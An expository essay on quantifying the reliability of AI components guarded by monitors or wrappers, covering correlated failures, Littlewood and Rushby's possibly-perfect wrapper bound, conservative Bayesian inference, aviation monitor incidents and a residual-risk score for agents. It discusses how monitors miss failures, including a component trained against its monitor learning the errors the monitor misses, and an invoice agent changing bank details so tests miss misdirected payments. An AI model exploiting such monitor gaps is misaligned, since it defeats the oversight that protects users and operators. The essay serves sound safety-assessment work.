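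Systems that act rarely take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles one input a month. A driving network is at the high-frequency end of that range, where testing takes longest.

Fixing each fault as it is found improves reliability, but the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini show this with records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years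 of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the same researchers write that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that readers had attributed to them. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence.

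### Why engineers cannot multiply two failure probabilities

Testing the component and the wrapper separately is enough to estimate how often both will fail together only if their failures are independent. In that case, if each fails on one demand in 1,000, multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million, with only 3,000 tests of each.

The shortcut fails because some demands are hard for both. Suppose one demand in 100 comes in thick fog, and the driving network and the monitor each fail on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggests. In general,

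P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B measure how hard each demand is for each part. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both, and engineers rarely know its value.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran each of 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

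Testing also cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose two versions each fail once per 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once per ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once per ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still probably record no joint failure.

### A wrapper that may have no faults

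In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a different pair of numbers that engineers can multiply. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough to make that claim at least plausible.

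Applied to a learned component and its wrapper, the argument uses the probability p_A that the component fails on a demand and the probability p_B that the wrapper is not perfect. A perfect wrapper is one that will never fail to prevent the harm in question, however long it runs. (Worn-out hardware needs a separate calculation.)

1. Harm occurs only if the component and the wrapper fail on the same demand.
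2. A perfect wrapper never fails, so harm occurs only if the component fails and the wrapper is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect wrapper fails every time the component does.
4. Whether the wrapper contains a fault is a fixed fact about it. If p_A is known, that fact does not change the chance that the component fails on this demand.
5. The probability of harm is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

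If the component fails on one demand in 1,000 and the wrapper has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Fog no longer invalidates the calculation, because a monitor that fails in fog is imperfect, and the third step already assumes that an imperfect monitor catches nothing.

The 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the wrapper prevents every harm of this kind, and a 1 per cent chance that it may prevent none. If a manufacturer fits the same wrapper to every car, a million demands should produce at most ten failures on average, but the likely result is no failures, with a small chance of about 1,000.

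The 1 per cent figure has to be based on a precise specification, a proof that the wrapper meets it, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they concede that nobody has experience of assessing such a probability. A track record would help. For example, if two of a company's last 200 wrappers with such proofs had contained dangerous faults, 1 per cent would be a fair starting point. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

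Testing alone may not help at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain that in the worst case, no number of passed tests raises confidence in perfection, because a wrapper with a tiny failure probability would pass them too. They therefore ask only that the wrapper be "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure probability is below some very small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that it isn't, the bound becomes

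ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

With ε at one in a million and the other numbers as before, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly more than for perfection.

### When an assessor's doubts go together

So far the calculation treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If the component fails a test, the assessor may begin to doubt that the developers understood the task, and so may trust the wrapper less too. A similar link arises when developers train a component against its monitor, because a fault in the monitor could have taught the component to make the errors that the monitor misses.

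Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the developers understood the task, in which case p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³. If they did not, p_A is 10⁻² and p_B is 10⁻¹. On average, p_A is about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and p_B about 1.1 × 10⁻², and multiplying these averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The assessor should instead multiply within each case and then average, which gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴

This is about eight times as high. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from causes common to both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement. They set aside a probability C for these causes and assume that the system is then certain to fail:

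probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values when no common cause is present. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear regulation recommends for claims about common causes. With 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

C limits how far a better wrapper can lower the bound. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the sum with a P_B of 10⁻³ and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so making the wrapper ten times as trustworthy reduces the bound by slightly less than half. No improvement to either part can bring the bound below 10⁻⁵.

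Littlewood and Rushby also describe a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 15 per cent. The assessor can therefore be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule does not limit how high that probability could be if either claim is wrong.

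### The cost of false interventions

A wrapper that may be perfect at preventing harm may still intervene when it should not. For a monitor that watches a continuously running component, Littlewood and Rushby add the two kinds of error together:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂)

In the first half, which covers missed failures, c₁ is the cost of one, F_A is how often the component fails, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. In the second half, which covers false interventions, c₂ is the cost of one, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause one, and F_B is how often a monitor with such a fault would intervene needlessly. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed failures and false interventions that come from shared parts, such as a sensor that both the component and the monitor use.

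If P₂ is 1 per cent and a faulty monitor would intervene needlessly once per 1,000 hours, the second half contributes one false intervention per 100,000 hours, plus M₂. That rate is tolerable for a warning light. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a false intervention could cause a crash, designers need a much stronger claim, such as a P₂ of one in a million, unless tests show that F_B is very low.

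American Airlines Flight 903 shows that even this is not enough. In May 1997, the crew of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main flight displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so no proof against that specification would have revealed the problem. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a rule matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure it as a failure rate.

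Efforts to prevent false alarms can also weaken a wrapper. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, so the backup depended on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms.

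### Monitors with known gaps

The possibly-perfect argument does not lower the failure bound when the monitor is known to be imperfect. The brake monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested missed about a quarter of the early driver's crashes, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is p_A × 1, the same as for the component alone. The monitor still prevents many crashes, but engineers can include that benefit in their estimate only by measuring the monitor's coverage, which may change when the component changes. The same applies to any learned classifier with a known miss rate.

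Littlewood and Rushby say that a single fault found in final testing destroys the claim that the wrapper is perfect, and that the engineers must then replace the whole wrapper. A developer who patches the fault and keeps the old 1 per cent estimate is ignoring evidence that the process produces faulty wrappers.

Engineers can sometimes rescue part of the argument by claiming perfection for a narrower task. Suppose a component makes a dangerous error on one demand in 1,000, and 76 per cent of those errors are of a kind that the monitor might handle perfectly. With a 1 per cent chance that it does not, and no credit for the other 24 per cent, the bound is

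0.76 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² + 0.24 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

Almost all of this total comes from errors outside the narrow claim, so a more rigorous proof for the monitor would barely change it. The argument works better for the invoice agent's daily limit, because the narrow claim there, that no more than £2,000 leaves the account in a day without approval, covers one kind of loss completely.

### The most pessimistic belief that fits

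Even when neither the learned component nor the wrapper can be assumed perfect, an assessor can combine test results with limited beliefs about how the two fail together. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins, and few assessors could justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements of prior belief. It considers every prior distribution consistent with those statements and reports the worst result after the tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach for a single system.

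*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) extends it to a system that fails only when both of its parts fail. In the paper's example, the assessor takes it as known that each part fails on one demand in 1,000.

1. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that the parts fail together no more often than independent parts would, which is at most 10⁻⁶.
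2. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the joint failure probability could be as high as 10⁻³, because the system can't do worse than either part alone. Before any testing, the worst case is therefore 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴.
3. The whole system then passes 2,000 demands. The most pessimistic prior now puts the 10 per cent doubt at a failure probability z of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. A much higher value would probably have produced a failure in the tests, and a much lower one would do less harm.
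4. Bayes' rule reduces the doubt to

0.1 × (1 − z)²⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × (1 − z)²⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 3.65 per cent

5. Averaging the two possibilities gives a failure probability of at most 2.06 × 10⁻⁵.

The 3/n rule gives 1.5 × 10⁻³ from the same 2,000 tests alone. This is a 95 per cent bound and the earlier figure is an average, so the two are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap comes from what the assessor believed before the tests. The next table shows how much that belief matters when the target is one failure in a million demands.

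| Failure probabilities of the two parts | Doubt before testing | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 10% | 43,667 |
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 1% | 1,055 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 10% | 10,642 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 5% | None |

These counts leave out the tests of each part's own failure probability. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 demands to establish. In the last row, the more reliable part alone is within a factor of ten of the target, so it is enough to have modest confidence that the two parts fail together no more often than independent parts would.

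An assessor who puts their doubt at 1 per cent instead of 10 saves more than 40,000 tests, so they need a good reason for the number. The only data Littlewood and Povyakalo cite come from Knight and Leveson's experiment, where 23 of 162 pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. That suggests a doubt of about 14 per cent, though the programs were not comparable with real safety systems. The method means assessors don't have to specify a prior in more detail than they can justify, but they can still be overconfident about the one number they must supply.

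### Failure types that have not yet appeared

A different calculation uses the failures that testers have already seen to estimate how many are of kinds they haven't. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If testers have recorded N failures, and N₁ of them are the only example of their type, then

probability that the next failure is of a new type ≈ N₁/N

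To see why, we can remove one recorded failure at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its type is new exactly when no other recorded failure shares it, which happens with probability N₁/N.

Suppose the invoice agent has made 200 recorded errors. Most are duplicate payments or misread amounts, but six are each the only error of their type. By this estimate, about 6/200, or 3 per cent, of future errors should be of new types. If the agent makes an error on one invoice in 1,000, it will make a new type of error on about three in 100,000. Because the estimate is based on only six cases, the true figure could easily be twice as high.

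The estimate depends on how people sort the errors into types. If they treat a misread amount in euros and a misread amount in dollars as different types, more errors will be the only one of their type, and the estimate will rise. The estimate also assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones, and it does not measure how harmful new errors will be. It could be 3 per cent whether the new errors are minor spelling mistakes or ways to empty the account.

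### A risk score for AI agents

Some researchers offer a single score for the risk that remains after controls are in place. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, trace how a fault or attack spreads through an AI system, for instance from a corrupted record to a bad decision to a harmful action. They then score that path:

R = (F × R_i × E × S × A) / K

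F is how often the threat arises, R_i how easily it reaches the system, E how easy it is to exploit, S how severe the final harm is, and A how much the harm spreads. K measures the effect of the controls as the probability of catastrophe within a set time under baseline controls, divided by the same probability under the chosen controls. Another term penalises time the system spends in a degraded state that no one can see.

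Over a window of 0.75 seconds, a simulated warehouse robot scores 2,563,283 and a banking agent that processes loan documents scores 966,412. Karim and colleagues state that readers should use the scores only for comparison, and that they have not calibrated them to money or physical harm. The scores are not probabilities either, since they exceed 1.

Even the comparison between the robot and the agent mostly reflects the numbers people entered. The product of the robot's severity and spread is 2.64 times the agent's, and its final score is 2.65 times as high. The researchers also ran 5,000 simulations of each case, and the averages were close to the calculated scores. But the simulations used the same model, so this checks the arithmetic, not whether real robots behave that way.

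No observation could refute a score of 2,563,283, because it does not predict anything countable. Parts of the calculation are more useful because engineers could test them. For the robot, K is 1.527 and the probability of catastrophe with controls is 0.506, which implies about 0.77 under the baseline. Engineers could inject the same fault into a real robot in a padded test area 1,000 times with each set of controls. The model would be wrong if the controls cut collisions from 770 to only 760, rather than to about 506.

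Giving the other terms units would make the whole score testable. F could be attacks per month and S a loss in pounds. The result would then be an expected monthly loss, which the company could compare with its records. The possibly-perfect calculation is already testable, since a single harm that the wrapper should have prevented would refute the claim that the wrapper is perfect.

### Hazards missing from the list

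None of these calculations measures the chance that the list of hazards is incomplete. Each depends on counting failures, and people can count only the failures they recognise. Good and Turing's estimate comes closest, but it covers only new types of recorded failure, not harms that nobody records. Littlewood and Rushby's C allows for doubt about the safety requirements, but its value is a judgement. A limit of 10⁻⁵ does not mean that anyone has found wrong requirements in only one in 100,000 systems.

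Nor does a failure probability cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds one demand that gets through can send it every day.

Suppose a company tests its invoice agent on 300,000 simulated invoices and counts a failure whenever money goes to a supplier who isn't on the approved list. It finds none and claims a failure probability below 10⁻⁵. If the agent can change an approved supplier's bank details, every test could have sent money to the wrong account and still counted as a success. Another 300,000 tests with the same definition of failure would halve the bound but still miss these errors. The company would learn more by tracing a few payments to the accounts that received them.
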